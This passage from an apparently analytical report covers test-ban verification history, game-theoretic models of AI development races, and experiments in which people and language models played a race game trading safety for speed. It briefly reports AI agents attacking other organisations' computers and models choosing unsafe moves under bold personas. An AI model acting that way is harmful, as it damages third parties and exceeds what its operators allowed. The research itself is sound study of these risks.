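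The delay had large consequences. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The partial treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development, because the superpowers moved their testing underground, which the treaty didn't cover.

Some of the missing research could have started earlier. Researchers could have installed standard instruments around the world and counted Soviet earthquakes without a nuclear explosion, and seismologists who studied quarry blasts had known for years that explosions and earthquakes produce different mixtures of waves. But the greatest improvements came after 1963, from monitoring real underground tests. An early start would have settled some of the disputes in Geneva, though probably not all.

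### Verification as a reason to refuse

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that verification had little to do with the choice of 150. The director of the US arms-control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits.

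The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Several senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, and the US government described Soviet violations as likely. The dispute was about how to convert the magnitude of the seismic waves, *m*, into the yield in kilotons, *Y*. Richards and Zavales give later formulas for the two countries' main test sites:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ *Y*
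- Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ *Y*

A legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1. Under the Nevada formula, that magnitude corresponds to a yield of about 470 kilotons. The formulas for the two sites differ mainly because hot rock deep below Nevada weakens seismic waves. American analysts knew they had to correct for this, but they needed Soviet data to work out by how much. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data once both sides had ratified it. The United States put off ratification, which delayed the exchange until 1988.

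van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents exaggerated the technical doubts because they wanted to keep testing. Paine worked for an environmental advocacy group, so this is not a neutral account, but the way officials arrived at 150 kilotons supports it.

Scientists also disagreed about whether anyone could verify a complete ban. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could verify one even if a state took extreme measures to hide small explosions. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* called a verifiable complete ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology could rule out very small tests. A paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, agreed that networks would miss some tests but left the decision about how much risk to accept to political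 and military judgement. More research can lower that risk, but not enough to satisfy someone who demands certainty.

### The second attempt

The monitoring system for a complete nuclear test ban began with two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that after a meeting of experts in 1973, they decided occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete and wanted a standing group with a political mandate. On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. The superpowers could take part without first agreeing on a ban.

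The group ran three large trials. In 1984, stations mostly sent short summaries of the signals they had detected. In 1991, they also sent full recordings, up to 3.1 megabytes a day. The third trial, which began in January 1995, used a prototype data centre in Virginia and included more than 50 countries. Its software later went to the treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna, and the system now handles 36 gigabytes a day.

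Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in January 1994. Under the mandate published by the Acronym Institute, negotiators were to take the group's work into account. Countries began signing the treaty in September 1996. Its monitoring system combines the seismic stations with networks that detect the sound of explosions underwater and in the air, and others that sample the air for radioactive material. The system is operating even though the treaty is still not in force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have yet to do so.

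| Date | What monitoring could do | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Identify 90% of events of 20 kilotons or more | A design for a better network, never built |
| 1963 | Detect tests in the atmosphere and oceans; underground tests disputed | A ban everywhere except underground |
| Around 1970 | Identify underground tests of about 5 kilotons in Nevada or 1 in Kazakhstan, with some extra stations | No limit on the size of underground tests |
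| 1974 | At least as much | A limit of 150 kilotons |
| 1996 | Locate explosions well below 1 kiloton in much of the northern hemisphere, unless muffled | A complete ban, not yet in force |

The kiloton figures for 1970 and 1996 are rough conversions from magnitudes.

### A treaty without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no system for checking that countries comply. Two years after signing it, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and led the largest biological weapons programme ever known. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet biologist who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed that the programme was ten times larger than Western governments had suspected.

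Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began a technical study of verification in 1991, 19 years after the treaty was signed. The United States rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001, and the convention still has no verification system.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty had no verification provisions either, yet its members have mostly kept to it. The main suspected breach is a double flash that an American Vela satellite recorded near the Prince Edward Islands in 1979. Other countries can detect an atmospheric explosion without anyone's permission. But a plant that makes biological weapons can look like one that makes vaccines, so even inspections might not have exposed Biopreparat. The Soviet Union might also have refused to sign a convention that required inspections, as it had refused extensive ones in the test-ban talks.

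### Did research or political will come first?

In the first test-ban talks, political will came before the verification research. The US government started Project Vela, its research program on detecting nuclear tests, ten months after formal negotiations opened, and Bates says the president expanded it to support the talks. Politics also decided part of what the 1963 treaty covered. The treaty banned tests in outer space, although a Pentagon panel had warned a year earlier that they would be hard to detect.

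Funding for verification research did not always rise when new talks began. The Pentagon research agency that ran Vela spent $31 million on seismic research in 1970 but only $8 million in 1979, when President Carter was seeking a complete test ban, according to the National Research Council. Part of that drop probably reflects the end of spending on the large seismic arrays of the 1960s.

The Group of Scientific Experts is the best example of research coming first, since it started nearly 18 years before the negotiations that used its work. But it did not cause those negotiations. The Soviet Union suspended its tests in 1991, France followed in 1992, and the US Congress then imposed a moratorium. The end of the Cold War and local opposition to Soviet testing explain these decisions better than any advance in seismology.

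Scher and Thiergart suggest that effective verification could help bring about agreements on AI. The test-ban record gives that idea only weak support, because two decades of fairly good monitoring did not produce a complete ban. It gives stronger support to having tools ready in case governments become willing to negotiate. Nobody in 1976 could have known that serious talks would start in 1994, and a group founded in 1994 could have contributed little to a treaty signed in 1996.

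### How far the comparison goes

AI is harder to monitor than nuclear explosions in most respects. Seismic waves cross borders whether or not a government cooperates, while a computation leaves few traces outside the building. A 5-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as much today as in 1958, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous project needs. As in biology, banned and permitted work can also use the same equipment, in this case chips. An agreement that covered only large, known data centres could push development into smaller or hidden ones, much as the 1963 treaty pushed testing underground.

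There is also less time to develop verification for AI. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for 20 years, but fully automated AI research may be only a few years away.

AI researchers have the advantage of being able to stage violations cheaply. Vela's project to test muffled explosions had spent more than $3.2 million by 1965 without starting to dig the cavity. A team with a rack of chips can run a forbidden training job, see whether its monitor detects it, and try a different disguise the same day. IFP wants industry and government to go further and build a fully verifiable data centre before any agreement exists, which would give negotiators a working prototype like the one in Virginia.

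## How does a race change what a developer spends on safety?

Until rivals agree on a limit and can check that everyone is keeping to it, each developer decides for itself how much to spend on safety. Formal models of AI races mostly predict that a developer takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind, especially if it would hate to see that rival win. Competition for customers can have the opposite effect, because accidents damage a company's reputation and reduce its sales.

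### A race in which precautions cost ground

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

- Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
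- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions have no effect.
- A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*.

The letter *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe win. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where the team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

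Taking every precaution lowers a team's score by one point, so *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops its precautions can overtake almost any careful rival if *µ* is 0.1, but rarely if *µ* is 10.

All the teams choose their safety levels at once. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

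Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the other team has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The second team therefore lets the leader win as long as

*s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

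With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. The second team could overtake only by dropping all its precautions, which would make disaster certain, and it considers disaster as bad as losing. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The second team could now overtake with a safety level of 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because losing is worth half of 0.6 to it, which is also 0.3. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

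If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it can't tell how close its rivals are. With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is then

*s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. The most capable team still wins, and weak teams take the biggest risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability.

In the remaining case, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *e* × *s* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for no benefit. The gain and the loss balance at

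*s* = *µ* / (*en*).

The table shows the chance of disaster for teams with an enmity of 1, calculated with the paper's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
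| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

### Why more rivals and more knowledge can add danger

Adding teams narrows the leader's average advantage. When *µ* is 1, the average gap between the two best teams is a third of a point with two teams and a sixth of a point with five, so the leader has to give up more safety to stay ahead. When nobody knows any capabilities, extra teams do harm because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking a risk.

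As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. A disaster then requires the winner to have low capability, and the best of five teams seldom does. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

Teams that don't know the capabilities are careful because they can't tell when cutting corners would help them win. A team that learns it is weak knows that it needs to take risks to win. If every capability is public, even a strong leader has to take risks when the second team is close, which happens far more often than every team being weak. This makes public knowledge the most dangerous case in much of the table. With less enmity, it can be safer than private knowledge. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1, the chance of disaster with two teams is 42% if capabilities are public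 and 56% if they are private.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers knew almost nothing, because nobody could say how hard AI would be to build. Developers today can test each other's released models and know roughly who is ahead, though they know less about unreleased models.

The dangerous information in the model is about capability, whereas an inspector checks conduct, such as whether a data centre is training a forbidden AI system. The result is therefore not an argument against verification. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that teams need to agree on a way out of the race. The result does support inspection methods that reveal as little as possible about how advanced a rival is.

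The model assumes that the highest score always wins, so the smallest lead is worth as much as a huge one. This makes a race look more dangerous than it should. The model also assumes that a team can remove all the risk by spending enough on safety and that a losing team can't cause a disaster, both of which make a race look too safe.

### What if the best team doesn't always win?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. Two states compete, and if the first state's score is ahead by *k*, its chance of winning is

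1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *k*)).

They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. With an *m* of 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning, so giving up safety for a small lead barely improves its chances. With an *m* of 50, the same lead gives it a 99% chance. As *m* grows without limit, the equilibrium becomes Δ/*e* again, so the 2013 model is the limiting case of this one.

Greater decisiveness (*m*) usually makes the race more dangerous, and it also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6, the value at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard, and states that learn they are close gain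 less by cutting corners.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and developers can predict what their effort will achieve. That seems to describe AI in 2026 better than AI in 2013. But a slight lead in AI may not bring a decisive victory, in which case winning is worth less to a developer than in the models.

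Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate the role of information. In October 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States sped up its own programme. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had had a large lead and had shown it. But the Soviet satellite Sputnik, also launched in October 1957, showed publicly that two close rivals were racing, and it made the United States hurry. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

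Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that losers are harmless. In this version, the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, because both states run dangerous tests during the race. When nobody knows any capabilities and enmity is 0.9, both states choose a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner's precautions counted, because each still bears all the lost performance from its own precautions but now controls only half of the risk. This version fits AI better, since the OpenAI agents that attacked other organisations' computers in 2026 did so without OpenAI having won anything.

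### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it causes a catastrophe. If the same total budget is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

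Beyond a certain number of firms, the race becomes so dangerous that AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

An invented example shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Four firms are racing, and there is a 30% chance that the race ends in catastrophe, in which case every firm would lose 40, including any that stayed out. A fifth firm would raise that chance to 32% by joining. It would have a one-in-five chance of winning, and a safe win is worth 10.

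The firm can expect to lose 12 if it stays out and 11.4 if it joins, because joining brings an expected loss of 12.8 from catastrophe and an expected gain of about 1.4 from winning. Joining is therefore slightly better, even though a firm certain to win would still expect to lose 6. If every firm could agree not to race, each would lose nothing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that developers don't wait because they see coming second as a threat to their existence and so undervalue the option of waiting.

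In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving firms more money or chips always speeds up AGI, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. Once there are so many firms that AGI isn't worth achieving, extra resources make it more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one.

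A firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly may cause its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. AI companies therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation while they continue to race, because a common rule removes the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with rivals. A cautious public AI project or a merger between firms can also help in some circumstances.

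The models give different predictions about the effects of a merger that also changes how much the remaining firms know. In all of them, though, a developer's safety level depends on its rivals as well as on its own opinion of the risk, so a chief executive who believes that AI might kill everyone can still choose a dangerous speed.

### When customers punish accidents

In the race models, everyone suffers equally from a disaster, whereas accidents in Tsoy's supply-chain model mostly hurt the firm whose product caused them. For example, a travel agency could use the supplier's AI model to build a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency would then face fines or a damaged reputation.

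The supplier first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Training consists of collecting more examples, and each new example prevents fewer accidents than the last.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking business from the other agencies. Those sales are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, which is why competition pushes safety spending above the level that would maximise the firms' joint profit. For *m* firms whose products have a similarity of *γ*, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the benefit that a firm gets from extra safety is

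(2 + *γ* × (*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

times the benefit to the industry. With five firms and a similarity of 0.8, that is 3.7 times. If doubling the number of examples halves the cost of accidents, each firm aims for about 1.9 times as much safety training as would be best for the industry's profits.

With more competitors, each firm earns smaller profits and aims for less safety. Competition raises the firms' safety spending only compared with what the same firms would spend if they coordinated.

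The supplier's safety work benefits every firm that uses its model, so the supplier has more reason to invest when it has more customers. With enough customers, it may invest so much that the firms do no safety work themselves. But it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. The firms might together be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't make a joint offer because each negotiates its fee separately. The supplier invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges for each use.

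Tsoy also works out how several kinds of regulation would affect safety.

| Policy | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety for finished products | None if products already meet it; otherwise it rises, and the supplier invests at least as much as before | Firms may stop using the AI model if the rule is too strict |
| Minimum safety for the supplier's model | The supplier may invest more; firms may then invest less, but total safety doesn't fall | The supplier may leave the market |
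| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits, which may slow adoption |
| Subsidies for safety work | Rises if the money goes to the firms when they already invest, and to the supplier when they don't | Costs public money |

In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation could make products less safe. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference partly to how the earlier model treats safety costs and competition. Tsoy's results assume perfect enforcement, meaning regulators can measure safety and fine anyone who falls short. For many of the dangers that concern AI safety researchers, nobody yet has a test good enough to enforce such a rule.

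Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. It also has only one supplier, so it leaves out the race between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The model explains well why a bank would test a customer-service chatbot carefully, but it is a poor guide to whether an AI developer would delay a new system that might escape its control.

Both kinds of model can therefore be right about the same company. A developer may spend heavily on preventing rude or false answers, which drive customers away, and too little on preventing a catastrophe, which would mostly harm people who are not its customers. Competition could be doing harm even while a developer's safety budget grows, because all the growth could be in work that customers pay for.

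### What people did in a race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race, whereas theory assumes that players work out their best choice. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment, and paired them as rival technology companies. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, about 44% of whom were South African.

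In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe one moved them a step and a half. Players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player got 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

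The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that people would be more careful at 90%. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation. A separate test of how much risk each person liked to take didn't predict their choices in the race.

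The payoffs may help explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. Two players who always choose Safe for nine rounds earn 59 points each, including half the prize. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and earns 110 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points. But if both players choose Unsafe every time, each can expect only about 7.

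After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. If a player had chosen Safe in the previous round and the opponent had chosen Unsafe, the odds of the player choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher than if both had chosen Safe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

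The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would move a person with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%. This effect is barely statistically significant if the analysis accounts for each player's first choice (*p* = 0.048), and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.11). The type of analysis that the researchers had planned in advance gives a similar estimate, which also narrowly misses significance. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

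Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. Harm to others is also central to the race models, but in the experiment a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. People might be more or less willing to endanger others than to gamble with their own £2.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same game with AI models in place of people. The main comparison used seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing the game 60 times, with the same three levels of risk.

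Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among the models, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it least often, at 17%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

The next table gives unsafe choices at each level of risk for the people and for the five models with published figures. The last row gives the prediction of a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. The figures for people leave out the first round.

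| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Theoretical prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The theory predicts an abrupt switch to safety when the risk is high, and none of these players follows it closely. Claude Opus 5 comes closer, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk.

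People also varied far more than any one model did. When the researchers sorted the plays into eleven common patterns, they found people in all of them, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's plays fell into three. A model can also match people's average and still respond to different things than they do. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it was almost no help in predicting what GPT-5-nano would do.

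The models' instructions also had a large effect. Pham and colleagues told the models to play executives with six different attitudes to risk. The share of unsafe choices was 51 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest attitude than with the most cautious, depending on the model. For GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, this effect was far larger than that of changing the maximum risk, but Claude Opus 5 responded at least as strongly to the maximum risk. If a company let an AI agent make such decisions, the agent's instructions could matter more than its built-in caution.

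They also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These rates don't show the steady rise in danger that we would expect from Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

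Some of the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, so it is hard to know whether a low unsafe rate reflects good planning or a habit of choosing whatever is labeled "safe".

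### What can a game show about a company?

Good intentions are not enough to prevent high risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. The leader knows exactly how likely a disaster is and wants to avoid it, but still accepts a 70% chance because any more caution would let a less careful competitor win. Anyone who rejects this conclusion for AI companies has to say which assumption fails. They could argue, for example, that a small lead brings little advantage or that safety work barely slows development.

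Several models reach similar conclusions, but most of them start from the same trade-off between speed and safety, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and focuses on the size of the effect. That size depends on parameters such as enmity and decisiveness, which nobody has measured for real companies. The results may also change if firms can adjust their speed during the race.

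The experiments show that some people respond to a rival's risk-taking with their own, even when the stakes are tiny. Companies might respond more cautiously than online participants, because they have lawyers, regulators and employees who may object or resign, or less cautiously, because they have investors and billions of dollars at stake. The copying result is the most useful one to look for in the companies' record, because it predicts that when one developer drops a precaution, others become more likely to drop theirs.

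All these games also leave out preparation. Players in the experiments could choose Safe in any round, and players in the formal models can buy safety at a fixed price whenever they want it. A real developer, however, can use a monitoring tool only if someone has already built it.

Suppose, as a change to the 2013 model, that earlier research halves the performance a team gives up for each unit of safety, so that a team's score is *c* − *s*/2. Dropping a precaution then gains a team half as much performance, and the leader's safety level rises from Δ/*e* to 2Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead would have the same effect.

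In this version, the teams turn all of the gain into safety. Trager's argument about security and performance gave less reason for hope, because developers could respond to better safety methods by relaxing other precautions. The conclusions differ because performance in the 2013 model matters only for winning. If customers also pay for performance, a developer has a reason to use part of the gain to make its product more capable.

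## When would competing developers wait for safety to catch up?

In the 2013 race model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to its rivals. Real developers can slow down, watch what a competitor does, and speed up again. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and examines why such coordination is hard.

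*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

The September model has these rules:

- Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A year of racing adds one unit of capability.
- Safety advances by *g* units a year, which is slower than a firm can race. Neither firm can change *g*.
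- There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard rate, which may grow with the distance.
- A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
- A firm's profit grows at a rate of *α* per unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate of *β* per unit of its rival's. *α* is larger than *β*, so both profit if they advance together.

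A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up, because the systems it has already built are still risky.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of *α* − *β* a year until disaster strikes. If both pace, meaning they advance at the same speed as safety, their profits grow at only *g* × (*α* − *β*), but nothing goes wrong. With a discount rate of *r*, each firm's future profits are worth

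- racing: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)
- pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g* × (*α* − *β*))

times its current yearly profit. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*).

If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.2 a year, both firms do at least as well by pacing once the hazard reaches 10% a year. At 9% a year they would earn more by racing, even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 59%. The firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

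### Why both firms may race anyway

This comparison assumes that both firms do the same thing, so it is not the full equilibrium condition. A firm deciding alone has to consider that its rival may race regardless. If the two firms are level and the rival races, slowing down brings no safety, because the rival crosses the threshold anyway.

A firm with a small lead has slightly more influence. Suppose it is level with safety and 0.1 units ahead of a rival that always races. If it paces until the rival catches up, it gets 0.2 years without danger and avoids 0.2 × *λ* of hazard. It also ends up with 0.1 units less capability than if it had raced, and loses about 0.1 × *α* of its later profits. Pacing is worthwhile only if *λ* is above (1 − *g*) × *α*, so racing remains an equilibrium up to that value.

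With *α* at 0.5 and *β* at 0.3, values chosen only for illustration, the model has three regions.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Can both firms race forever? | Can both firms pace forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Yes | No |
| 10% to 25% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 25% a year | No | Yes |

If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

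Between 10% and 25%, both firms would earn more by pacing, but each would still race if it expected the other to. Each can keep the other pacing by threatening to race from then on if the other speeds up. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

### How far behind can safety be?

All of this assumes that safety has kept up so far. If the firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up. Their profits don't grow during the pause and some danger remains, so a long enough pause isn't worth it to them.

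Suppose the hazard in the example is 15% a year and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. Under the model's formulas, two firms that are level would pause if safety could catch up within slightly less than a year, and would race forever if it needed longer. They would therefore race if safety were 18 months behind. Another seven months' worth of safety research done beforehand would shorten the wait to 11 months, and both firms would then prefer to pause.

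Early safety work can therefore make the firms more careful and their systems less dangerous. In the model, safety advances by itself, so the model doesn't show who would pay for this work.

### Faster safety progress and secret development

Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because a firm that paces gives up less growth. In the example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 5% and 12.5% a year.

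Faster safety progress may still leave racing as an equilibrium. If the hazard grows in proportion to how far the firms are ahead of safety, it also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms don't get as far ahead. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms may then race even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. With the example's numbers, this happens if each unit of distance ahead adds less than 5 percentage points a year to the hazard. Good safety research makes cooperation more attractive, but firms still have to expect each other to cooperate.

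Waiting for safety to catch up is harder when a firm can hide what it is developing. In another version of the model, a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys the system, after a fixed delay during which it can race in secret. With *g* at 0.5, six months of secret racing gives the firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed development, and its rival responds too late to catch up.

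In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Under the example's assumptions, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 22 months at a hazard of 15% a year, but about four months at 11%. When pacing is barely better than racing, a small secret lead is enough to tempt a firm to race. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay.

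Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their internal research. Openness deters cheating in their analysis because rivals can respond to what they learn. In the 2013 model, public knowledge of capabilities often increased danger, but teams could not react to what they learned.

### What if stopping is permanent?

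*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two models, leaves out safety progress, so its firms have nothing to wait for. Each of the two firms advances until it stops for good, and only further development adds danger. A firm wants to continue as long as the percentage increase in its profits from another step exceeds the hazard that step adds.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, there is an upper limit on how long they race. In one example, competition for market share raises the limit from 1.0 to 3.5 units of time. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first falls behind and is still exposed to the risks its rival takes.

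If trust is so low that each firm thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, somewhat better monitoring can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh find that still faster monitoring restores the incentive to stop. A verification system only slightly better than intelligence reports may therefore do less than its funders hope.

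### Eighteen months or sixty-nine?

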